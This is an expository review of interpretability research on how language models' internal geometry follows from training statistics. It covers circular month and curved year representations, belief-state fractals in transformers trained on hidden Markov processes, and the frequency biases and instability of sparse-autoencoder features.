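Months and years have an order, which yes-or-no attributes can't describe. Language models arrange the months in a circle and years along a curved line. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives both shapes from the single assumption that how often two words co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the distance in time or space between the things they name. January and February, for example, should have the same entry in M* as June and July.

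Four seasons are enough to show how this works. Suppose M* has an entry of 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Moving every season forward by one leaves this matrix unchanged, so shifting an eigenvector by one season must give an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Sines and cosines meet this requirement because a shifted wave is a mixture of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency.

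The eigenvalues are 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The eigenvector for 2.2 gives all four seasons the same score, so it disappears when we centre the vectors by subtracting their average. Multiplying each remaining eigenvector's scores by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the coordinates.

| Season | First component (λ = 0.8) | Second component (λ = 0.8) | Third component (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
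| Winter | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Summer | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

The first two components place the seasons on a circle in calendar order. The third raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. The first two components have equal eigenvalues, so the calculation doesn't determine where on the circle winter falls.

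With twelve months there are more waves, which complete one, two, three or more cycles a year. Their sizes depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential fall fits both months and years well. In that case, the variance of a wave with n cycles is proportional to

1 / (1 + σ²π²n²),

where σ is the distance, in half-years, over which co-occurrence falls by a factor of about 2.7. If σ is 1, the wave with one cycle has 3.7 times the variance of the wave with two. A model with few dimensions will therefore keep the circle and lose the finer detail.

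Years don't wrap around, so their waves don't have to complete whole cycles. The slowest wave rises from low values for early years to high values for late ones, and the next separates the middle of the period from both ends. Plotted against each other, these two waves form an arch, and the faster waves add ripples to it.

### Ripples in a character count

Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters since the last line break on a similar rippled curve. They averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between the averages. When they replaced this six-dimensional part of the activity with the average for a different count, the model changed its prediction of where the line would break.

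They explain the ripples as a compromise like those in efficient coding. Giving each count its own dimension would use 150 dimensions, but a single dimension would not separate neighbouring counts well enough. In their toy model, 150 points lie on a circle, and each should be similar only to its neighbours. Keeping the top five eigenvectors of the matrix of these similarities produces a rippled curve. As a side effect of the compression, similarity falls below zero as points get further apart and then rises again. The same pattern appears in Claude's activity.

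This supports the rule for compressing a set of similarities but doesn't show where the similarities come from. Gurnee and colleagues chose the pattern of similarities in their toy model. The character count rarely appears in the text, so word co-occurrence can't supply that pattern directly. Exact translation symmetry would also make every counting feature cover an equally wide range, but the ranges in Claude differ in width.

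### Tests on Wikipedia and language models

Karkada and colleagues tested the symmetry on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They used the counts to estimate how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance, and calculated the shapes the embeddings should form. The embeddings of the months formed the predicted circle, and those of the years from 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curve. The theory gave the right frequencies and relative sizes for the waves but usually the wrong overall scale. This is partly because it assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, while the real matrix has about as many negative as positive ones.

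The researchers calculated these embeddings from M* rather than training them with word2vec. The match therefore shows that the text has the symmetry, which was not guaranteed, but not that a trained network would learn the same geometry. The evidence for that comes from the earlier comparison with word2vec and from language models. In Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, the activations for months formed a similar circle, and those for years formed a similar curve.

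Departures from the predicted shapes had recognisable causes. "May" was out of place in the Wikipedia embeddings because it is also a common verb, so the researchers left it out when they calculated the components. In Gemma, it was in the right place if the prompt made clear that it was a month. The curve for years had kinks at the years of the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses far more than the surrounding years.

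Places should follow the same rule in two dimensions. For the 48 contiguous US states, the largest components should vary slowly across the map, and they roughly did in word embeddings and two Gemma models. The researchers set the strength and range of the theoretical co-occurrence by eye, though they report that the predicted patterns hardly depend on these values. They also left out the largest component in Gemma 2 2B, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. That component came from how the model splits text, so geography would not have predicted it.

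Slow waves also explain why simple readouts work so well. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that a linear readout of a language model's activity can recover the dates of events and the latitude and longitude of places. A sum of sines can approximate a straight line, and each faster wave improves the approximation. In theory, doubling the number of components should halve the squared error for years, while halving the error for places should take four times as many components. In a test on the years from 1900 to 2020, the error on the years used to fit the readout fell at about the predicted rate.

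### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

The circle does not come only from how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues replaced every month–month entry in M* with the value expected by chance, which has the same effect on M* as removing the sentences in which two months appear together. In the 1,000-dimensional embeddings they then calculated, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors closely matched the entries that had been replaced.

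The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The researchers describe this with a hidden variable, the time of year t. Each word i has a preferred time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is largest at zero and averages zero over the year. If the time of year is the only thing that connects two words, averaging over t gives

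P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K depends only on the gap between their preferred times. The symmetry that was an assumption for months now follows from the hidden variable, and it covers every seasonal word. The eigenvalues of the seasonal components grow with the number of such words, while the months account for only 144 entries. Deleting those entries therefore has little effect when the seasonal vocabulary is large.

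A further experiment supports this account. When the researchers again removed the month–month entries, combining the twelve months with ten strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle. Using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead did not restore the order of the months.

The circle survives the altered entries because the embeddings have fewer dimensions than there are words. They therefore keep only patterns that many words share, and these patterns fill in the missing relationships. If the embeddings had as many dimensions as words, they could reproduce the altered entries exactly, and the circle would be lost. This reliance on shared patterns makes the prediction more robust than one based on a few counts, since two texts could differ in how they mention months and still produce the same circle.

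### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. If rearranging the words in certain ways leaves the co-occurrence matrix unchanged, those rearrangements determine which shapes the embeddings can take, and the counts determine how large each shape is.

They tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving all the chords up by the same interval, or exchanging major and minor chords by inversion, should leave the co-occurrence counts roughly unchanged. A matrix with exactly this symmetry needs only 19 numbers instead of 300, and it explained 82% of the variation in the real matrix. The theory's leading pair of components was the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of chords in music theory. The chord positions predicted by the theory had an average cosine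 similarity of 0.98 with the embeddings, where 1 is a perfect match.

Stars were a harder test. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that language models represent stars and constellations on a sphere that matches their positions in the sky. Storan and colleagues predicted that finer waves on the sphere should also appear, and found them in the expected order in five of seven models. But they could not derive the sphere from ordinary text. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of star names was almost uncorrelated with the stars' positions (0.01). They then tested 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which the relationship was significant. Embeddings from these four had an average similarity of 0.55 with the true positions, compared with 0.92 for the best-matching part of Mistral Large 2's activity.

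Simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would close the gap, and a large model may well have been trained on that much. But the researchers chose these books because their co-occurrence counts matched the layout of the sky. Someone who knew only that a model had been trained on a mixture of texts could not have used this method to predict that it would have a map of the sky.

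### From geometry to concepts

The predictions for months, years and chords need very few adjustable parameters, but a researcher must first choose the set of words, and Storan and colleagues warn that many sets will have no symmetry. The full matrix M* determines the features of the whole vocabulary without such a choice. Those features are mostly topics, followed by mixtures that are hard to name, and a nameable concept may be spread over several features. Karkada, Simon and colleagues found that the difference between verb forms such as "went" and "going" consisted mainly of a few large components. Many of these related to history or change over time, but none was tense itself.

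Co-occurrence counts leave out much of what a sentence means, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contribute the same pairs. But language models learn pairwise statistics before more complex ones, which may explain why their geometry often resembles that of word embeddings. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to simplified models that predict the next word, and again finds that concepts emerge as principal components of the training statistics. Neither result predicts which features a large model will build from longer passages.

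Even a correct shape can mislead us about the concept. The days of the week form a circle in language models, but a point between Monday and Tuesday may not mean something like Monday night. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, by moving the model's activity around the circle in equal steps. When the steps were made in an early layer, later activity changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. The in-between reading might still seem to follow from *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), which reports that distances along such curves correlate strongly with changes in a model's behaviour.

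Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the gaps between days represent anything. Moving the activity halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt left the model unsure between two days, the activity moved towards the centre of the circle instead of settling between the days. Behaviour changed smoothly only when they moved the activity in a late layer, close to the output. Weekdays are separate categories, so a continuous property such as colour might give a different result, but they have not yet tested one.

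## Belief states in transformers trained on hidden Markov processes

A language model has to predict the next token from all the preceding tokens in order, whereas co-occurrence counts ignore word order. This task gives researchers another way to forecast what a network will represent. To predict well, the network should keep any information about the past that helps predict the future, and it can drop the rest. If researchers know the process that generates a sequence, they can calculate what a perfect predictor would keep and look for it in a trained network.

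Most tests use hidden Markov processes, which move between hidden states and emit a visible token at each step. The probability of each move depends only on the current state.

### What a predictor has to remember

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen et al., 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, producing sequences such as 010011011010. A sequence of 300 symbols contains 100 random bits and shows where the process is in its cycle, which takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to record. Only the position in the cycle helps to predict what comes next. A code for predicting the future should therefore ignore the random bits, even though they take up nearly all of a code that reproduces the past exactly.

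Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information as the mutual information between past and future,

I = S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′),

where S(T) is the entropy of a stretch of length T. In the example, a long stretch has an entropy of T/3 + 1.6 bits. The parts proportional to length cancel, which leaves 1.6 bits. The same cancellation happens in any process whose statistics stay the same over time, so predictive information always grows more slowly than the length of the past, and most of a long past is useless for prediction. It may level off, as it does here. It grows logarithmically if the observer can keep refining estimates of a fixed number of unknown parameters, and as a power of T if no fixed number of parameters is enough. Bialek and colleagues saw hints that language belongs to the last class.

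To find what a predictor must keep, we can group together all pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that knowing the group is as good for prediction as knowing the whole past, which makes the group a sufficient statistic. *What Is a Macrostate?* explains that it is also minimal, because any other grouping that predicts equally well must make the same distinctions and perhaps some unnecessary ones. The information bottleneck requires someone to choose a target and how much information about it to give up for compression. Here the target is the whole future, and the summary must keep all the information the past contains about it.

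The whole future matters even for a network that learns only to predict the next token. In the example process, an observer who has seen only 01 knows that the next symbol is the random bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who has seen only 10 can't tell whether the 1 or the 0 was the random bit, so for them the next symbol is also equally likely to be 0 or 1. But only the first observer knows that 0 and then 1 will follow the next symbol, so a network that merged the two cases would make worse predictions later. Recurrent networks carry forward only their internal state, and the best predictors among them provably must keep such distinctions. Transformers can look back at earlier tokens, so Shai and colleagues treat the claim that they also keep these distinctions as a hypothesis to test.

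### Updating a belief

The main test used the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits A, B or C. State 1 emits A 85% of the time and B and C 7.5% of the time each. State 2 favours B and state 3 favours C by the same proportions.

An observer who sees only the letters can calculate the probability of each state. Researchers call this list of probabilities a belief state. If the current belief is η and the next letter is x, the new belief is

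η′ = ηTₓ / (sum of the entries of ηTₓ),

where the matrix Tₓ holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x. The table follows an observer who sees A and then B.

| Step | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any letter | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After the process may have moved | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
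| Times each state's probability of emitting B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| After B, scaled to add up to 1 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

Seeing B before A would swap the probabilities of states 1 and 2, so the belief depends on the order of the letters.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller one nearer one of the corners. Ten letters can form 59,049 sequences, and because the same three maps apply at every step, the resulting points form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. Anyone who knows the process can draw this fractal before training a network.

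### The pattern inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, with four layers and 64 dimensions, to predict the next letter. They recorded its final-layer activity for every possible input and used linear regression to map that activity to beliefs. With this map, they found a plane in which the activity formed the predicted fractal.

A regression from 64 dimensions to a two-dimensional pattern might succeed by chance, so the researchers ran several controls. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture alone.

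Each belief in Mess3 gives different next-token probabilities, so that process cannot show that the network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token. The researchers therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. No two symbols are correlated, so pairwise counts would reveal no structure. An optimal observer of this process moves between 36 beliefs, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances in the transformer's activity matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31).

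This second pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers. The final layer needs only the next-token probabilities, so it can drop other distinctions. The theory therefore predicts what information the network will hold, but not which layers will hold it.

It doesn't predict the format either. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The finding that trained networks do represent them linearly comes from experiments.

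### How attention constrains the updates

Bayesian updating is sequential, because each belief depends on the one before. A transformer's attention mechanism instead handles all the tokens at once and adds up a weighted contribution from each. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a sum should look like for Mess3. Each letter shifts the belief by the amount it would if the observer had seen nothing else. The shift shrinks with every later step by a factor of 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to each other state. In the example above, x is 0.05 and the factor is 0.85, so A followed by B gives

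(0.33, 0.33, 0.33) + 0.85 × (0.52, −0.26, −0.26) + (−0.26, 0.52, −0.26) ≈ (0.51, 0.63, −0.14).

The correct belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), and the sum isn't even a set of probabilities.

In one-layer transformers, the activity just after attention formed a fractal that closely matched this formula and differed from the fractal of correct beliefs. The next part of the layer, which processes each position separately, then transformed it into the correct one. The formula worked best when each state emitted its own letter 20% to 60% of the time.

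If x is above 1/3, the process changes state so often that the factor becomes negative, and a letter's influence changes sign at every step. A single attention head cannot reproduce this alternation because attention weights cannot be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that transformers with one head learned an incomplete version of the pattern and predicted less well, while those with two heads learned it properly. Predicting this difference required knowledge of both the data and the architecture.

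### Several hidden variables at once

Text depends on many hidden variables. Five processes with three states each have 243 joint states, so a full belief about them takes 242 numbers. Five separate beliefs take only 10 numbers, and they lose no information if the processes are independent given the observed tokens.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer would represent beliefs about several processes jointly or separately. They merged the outputs of five processes of this size into single tokens, with 432 possible tokens, so that nothing in the input marked the separate processes. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's activity, close to the 10 predicted for separate beliefs and far below the 135 needed for the joint form. The network represented each process in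 roughly its own plane, at right angles to the others. The result was similar in networks with 480 dimensions, which is enough for the joint form.

They then replaced some tokens with random ones. Because the observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, its beliefs about the five processes become linked, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activity to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. When there was heavy noise, the networks later used more dimensions and predicted better. Optimal prediction alone would not lead us to expect the early lower-dimensional code, which seems to come from how networks learn.

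*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri et al., 2026) extended the work to processes that influence one another, called agents. Transformers again kept a separate belief about each agent. When the researchers replaced one of these beliefs in the network's activity with a belief from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied. This shows that the network uses these beliefs to make predictions. Networks trained on some other processes were harder to steer in this way.

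A network's representation also depends on which parts of the process it observes. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions, the beliefs about the two agents became entangled, and representing them exactly took about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The networks' activity also rose from an average of 16 dimensions to 27. Two networks that observe different parts of the same world may therefore divide it up differently. Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any joint process can be described as a set of interacting agents. A process may allow several such descriptions, and nobody yet knows which one a transformer would use.

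### Descriptions smaller than the hidden states

Some processes would need infinitely many hidden states. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) studies two of these that the update rule above can track with only three numbers, provided that the numbers don't have to be probabilities. One process has the mathematics of a single quantum bit, and the other does not fit any finite quantum system. A network needs no quantum hardware to follow these rules, because its activity is a list of real numbers, which can follow them as easily as the rules of ordinary probability.

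Transformers and several kinds of recurrent network learned the small descriptions. The angles between belief vectors in the networks matched the theory (R² of at least 0.99) much better than they matched an ordinary probabilistic approximation based on the last three tokens (0.36 to 0.56). Untrained networks gave a poor fit. A forecaster who assumed a finite set of hidden states would have predicted the wrong geometry for these two processes, so the forecast should start from the smallest description that preserves predictions of the future. The agreement between architectures is good evidence that the geometry comes from the data.

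### Language models and natural text

All of these networks learned from artificial sequences. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, without further training. Most of the processes were new, so the models had to infer them from the prompt. In the best layers, a linear readout recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced the encoded belief with another, the models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief.

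High scores are weaker evidence than they look, because sequences of unrelated letters also scored fairly high for most kinds of process. The structured sequences usually scored higher, by a margin that roughly followed the theory. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well, yet the models were typically only about as accurate as a simple predictor that uses the last four or so letters.

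Hidden variables can also be continuous. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that a language model's beliefs about the mean and spread of a distribution lie on smooth, curved surfaces.

Natural text is harder to study because nobody can write down the process that generates it. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) addressed this by adding one known variable to otherwise ordinary text. Jerpelea pushed a language model's activity along one of eight unrelated directions as it wrote, switching between them according to a Markov process that moved between neighbours on a ring. A smaller transformer was then trained on about 100 million tokens of this text. A linear readout of its activity only partly recovered the correct belief about the active direction, with an R² of 0.49. A transformer trained on text in which the directions followed one another in random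 order scored 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score came from recognising the current direction and little from learning which directions tend to follow which.

The experiment also connects beliefs to concepts. A belief gives the probability of each of the eight values, while a concept's geometry is how the network arranges the values themselves. Jerpelea averaged the activity for each value, using only tokens before the first switch so that traces of a neighbouring value could not create a ring. The averages still contained a ring, which explained 38% of the variation between them. Of the 2,520 possible orders, the true one fitted best. The months form a circle in word embeddings because of which words appear together, whereas this ring came from the order in which hidden states followed one another.

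The process behind real text is far more complex than one planted variable. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that text often keeps getting more predictable as the context grows to about 10,000 characters. The predictive information in English is therefore still growing at that length, and no short summary of the past can contain all of it. Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that an exact belief about natural language would need more dimensions than a transformer has, so any real model must compress it. As in efficient coding, a forecaster then has to work out which distinctions can be lost with the least harm to prediction. Shai and colleagues suggested applying rate–distortion theory to beliefs, but that still requires knowing the process that generates the text.

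Without that knowledge, researchers can only search trained models for patterns that look like beliefs. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for groups of features in Gemma-2-9B whose joint activity fills a triangle or a similar shape. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. The most promising group seemed to separate first, second and third person, though the second-person corner was hard to identify reliably. It was the only group that also gave a convincing result when Levinson used it to steer the model's output. Grammatical person is a plausible hidden variable of text, but Levinson found it by examining the trained model and labelling the corners afterwards.

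## Concept frequency and compression in large language models

Researchers can count how often text mentions a concept even without knowing the process that generates the text. Efficient coding suggests that a language model will have features for the concepts that text mentions often and lack them for rare ones. Most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These tools are also efficient coders, so a preference for common concepts may come from the tool rather than the model.

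### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The first takes the model's activity x for one token and calculates a strength for each feature i in the dictionary,

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ),

where the vector eᵢ and the constant cᵢ are learned. The second layer gives each feature a direction dᵢ and adds up the directions in proportion to the strengths:

x′ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ.

Training minimises the average of

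‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖.

This is nearly the same objective that Olshausen and Field used for images, and its penalty also keeps all but a few features inactive on any token. The penalty here includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, whereas their method fixes that length. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each token.

After training, researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describe what those texts have in common. They often use another language model to write the descriptions.

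### The frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries of features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to many kinds of error in computer code.

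They also asked which concepts had their own feature. They gave the model the name of a concept, took the five features most active on the last token, and had a language model describe each feature. A person then judged whether the concept was the main part of any description. The test covered chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group.

The probability that a concept had a feature rose along an S-shaped curve as the concept became more common in the training text. It passed 50% at a frequency that was always slightly lower than one divided by the number of live features (those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens).

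| Features in the dictionary | Live features | Frequency for a 50% chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 1.0 million | Just below 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 2.7 million | Just below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 12 million | Just below 1 in 12 million |

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

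However, the model was the same in all three rows. The threshold fell about twelvefold because the dictionary grew, so it doesn't measure where the model stops representing concepts. Claude could list all of London's boroughs when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues point out that a concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of features. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. They also trained the dictionaries on text much like Claude's own training data, so they could not tell whether the concept frequencies in that text or in Claude's training data mattered.

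### The autoencoder's own budget

The tool could produce such a threshold by itself. Suppose a network represents every concept with a strength of 1, in directions that don't overlap, and λ is 0.2. If the dictionary has no feature for a concept, the error is 1 whenever the concept occurs. If the dictionary has one, the feature's best strength is 0.9, which leaves an error of 0.01 and adds a penalty of 0.18. The feature therefore lowers the sum of error and penalty by 0.81 each time the concept occurs, so its total benefit is proportional to the concept's frequency. A dictionary with room for N features should contain features for the N most common concepts, even though the network represents all concepts equally well.

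The frequencies of words and many other things roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n. The rarest concept in a dictionary of N concepts would then have a frequency proportional to 1/N, much like the thresholds in the table. Templeton and colleagues mention Zipf's law as a possible explanation for this pattern.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) makes the link to coding theory explicit by treating the number of active features as the rate and the squared reconstruction error as the distortion. It assumes that the sender and receiver share the dictionary, so the dictionary doesn't add to the rate.

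In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activity known to contain 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time. All had the same typical strength, but their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 316,000. Each autoencoder had room for exactly 3,200 features and was given the correct number of active ones. Three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Someone who saw only the features the autoencoders learned might have concluded that the rare ones did not exist.

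All four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance in the activity, so a good reconstruction doesn't mean that an autoencoder has found the right features. Even when every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them but the other three types recovered almost none, so frequency was not the only problem.

The budget can also explain why large dictionaries split common concepts into finer ones. The smallest dictionary for Claude had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, although it still lacked features for many London boroughs. Suppose a concept occurs on 1 token in 1,000 and has two variants, each a distance of 0.3 from their average. Ignoring the penalty, an extra feature that separates the variants removes a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09 each time the concept occurs, or 0.00009 per token. An extra feature for an unrelated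 concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens removes a squared error of 1 each time, or 0.00001 per token. Splitting the common concept therefore reduces the error nine times as much as adding the rare one.

The penalty can distort features too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a problem called absorption. A dictionary may have a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion", but the general feature does not activate on "lion". If the two directions are at right angles and both have length 1, the penalty is 2 for using both features and about 1.41 for using one feature that combines them. The autoencoder reduces the penalty by making the general feature less accurate.

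### Features that change with the random seed

The features in a dictionary depend partly on the random weights its training starts from, which suggests that a dictionary doesn't simply list the model's features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activity in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close match in the other dictionary. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their 32,768 features in Pythia 160M, a small open model, and 30% of their roughly 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the others.

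Many of the unshared features still had clear descriptions, so an interpretable feature is not necessarily reproducible. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. Autoencoders trained with the penalty described above overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used this penalty and smaller dictionaries found overlaps above 90%. How consistent a model's features appear therefore depends partly on the autoencoder used to find them.

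How often a feature is active only partly predicts whether it appears in more than one dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that the most active features appeared in all nine dictionaries and the least active in only one, but many unshared features were active more often than shared ones. *Position* (2025), which argues for more attention to consistency, reports that common features are easier to reproduce and that this link gets stronger as dictionaries grow.

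Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a less pessimistic account. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, and most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to surface details such as word fragments. Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features.

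The unstable features of different dictionaries also covered much the same region of the activity space but divided it along different axes, which is the rotation problem again. A forecast could therefore be right about which region a model uses even when no single feature in that region is reproducible. Researchers who keep only stable features would get a more reliable list, but it would favour common concepts even more.

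Korznikov and colleagues raised a further doubt by comparing trained autoencoders with restricted ones. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. On activity from Gemma-2-2B, these autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on three standard tests:

| Test | Directions kept near random | Fully trained |
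|---|---|---|
| Does a written description predict when the feature is active? | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Can one feature identify a concept, such as a profession? | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Can edits to features change one fact and leave others alone? | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One reason may be that a dictionary with tens of thousands of directions will contain some that match a given concept by chance. Shi and colleagues point out that the network does not necessarily use a feature that people can describe well. "Near random" is a loose description, though, since a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

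Some theoretical work supports the idea that a model has one correct set of features. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue that a well-trained classifier represents the hidden variables behind its data up to a linear transformation. If those variables are sparse enough, sparse coding can then recover them even when they outnumber the network's dimensions. The argument holds only if the network reaches the best possible solution and the data has such variables.

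*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) addresses whether the dictionary is unique. If features occur in sufficiently rich combinations, no other dictionary can give a shorter exact description of the activity, and any smaller dictionary needs a description at least twice as long. The theory predicts that features in small dictionaries will persist in larger ones, and that dictionaries trained on different data will overlap. Feature splitting seems to count against the first prediction, although the theorem covers only exact descriptions and real autoencoders leave part of the activity unexplained. In the largest study, Templeton and colleagues reported only that theirs explained at least 65% of the variance.

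### A threshold measured without a dictionary

The best evidence that frequency affects the model itself comes from *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith et al., 2025), which used no autoencoder. The study examined 24 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, the researchers used eight examples to fit a linear map from the model's activity for the subject ("France") to its activity when it predicts the object ("Paris"). They then used the map to edit the subject's activity and checked how often the model switched to another object, such as "Rome". A relation counted as nearly linear if the edit succeeded more than 90% of the time.

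The researchers searched the training data for sequences that mentioned both the subject and the object. The average number of these co-occurrences for a relation correlated with the success rate of the edits at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for counts of subjects alone and 0.59 for counts of objects alone. Relations were usually close to linear once their pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B.

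The OLMo thresholds held throughout training. Relations that passed the threshold within the first 41 billion tokens were already linear then, and others became linear later as their counts rose. This suggests that the absolute number of examples matters, whereas a fixed capacity would make a concept's share of the text matter. A count of 1,000 co-occurrences is 1 per 41 million tokens after 41 billion tokens, but 1 per 2 billion after 2 trillion. A count-based threshold looks more like an effect of learning than of scarce capacity, although the higher threshold in the smaller OLMo model could reflect either.

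The method does not favor frequent relations as a dictionary does, because it uses the same number of examples for each. But the threshold concerns the format of the model's knowledge, not whether the model has it. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, which is below the threshold. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B still named the right constellation for 84% of stars, though edits with the linear map worked only 44% of the time.

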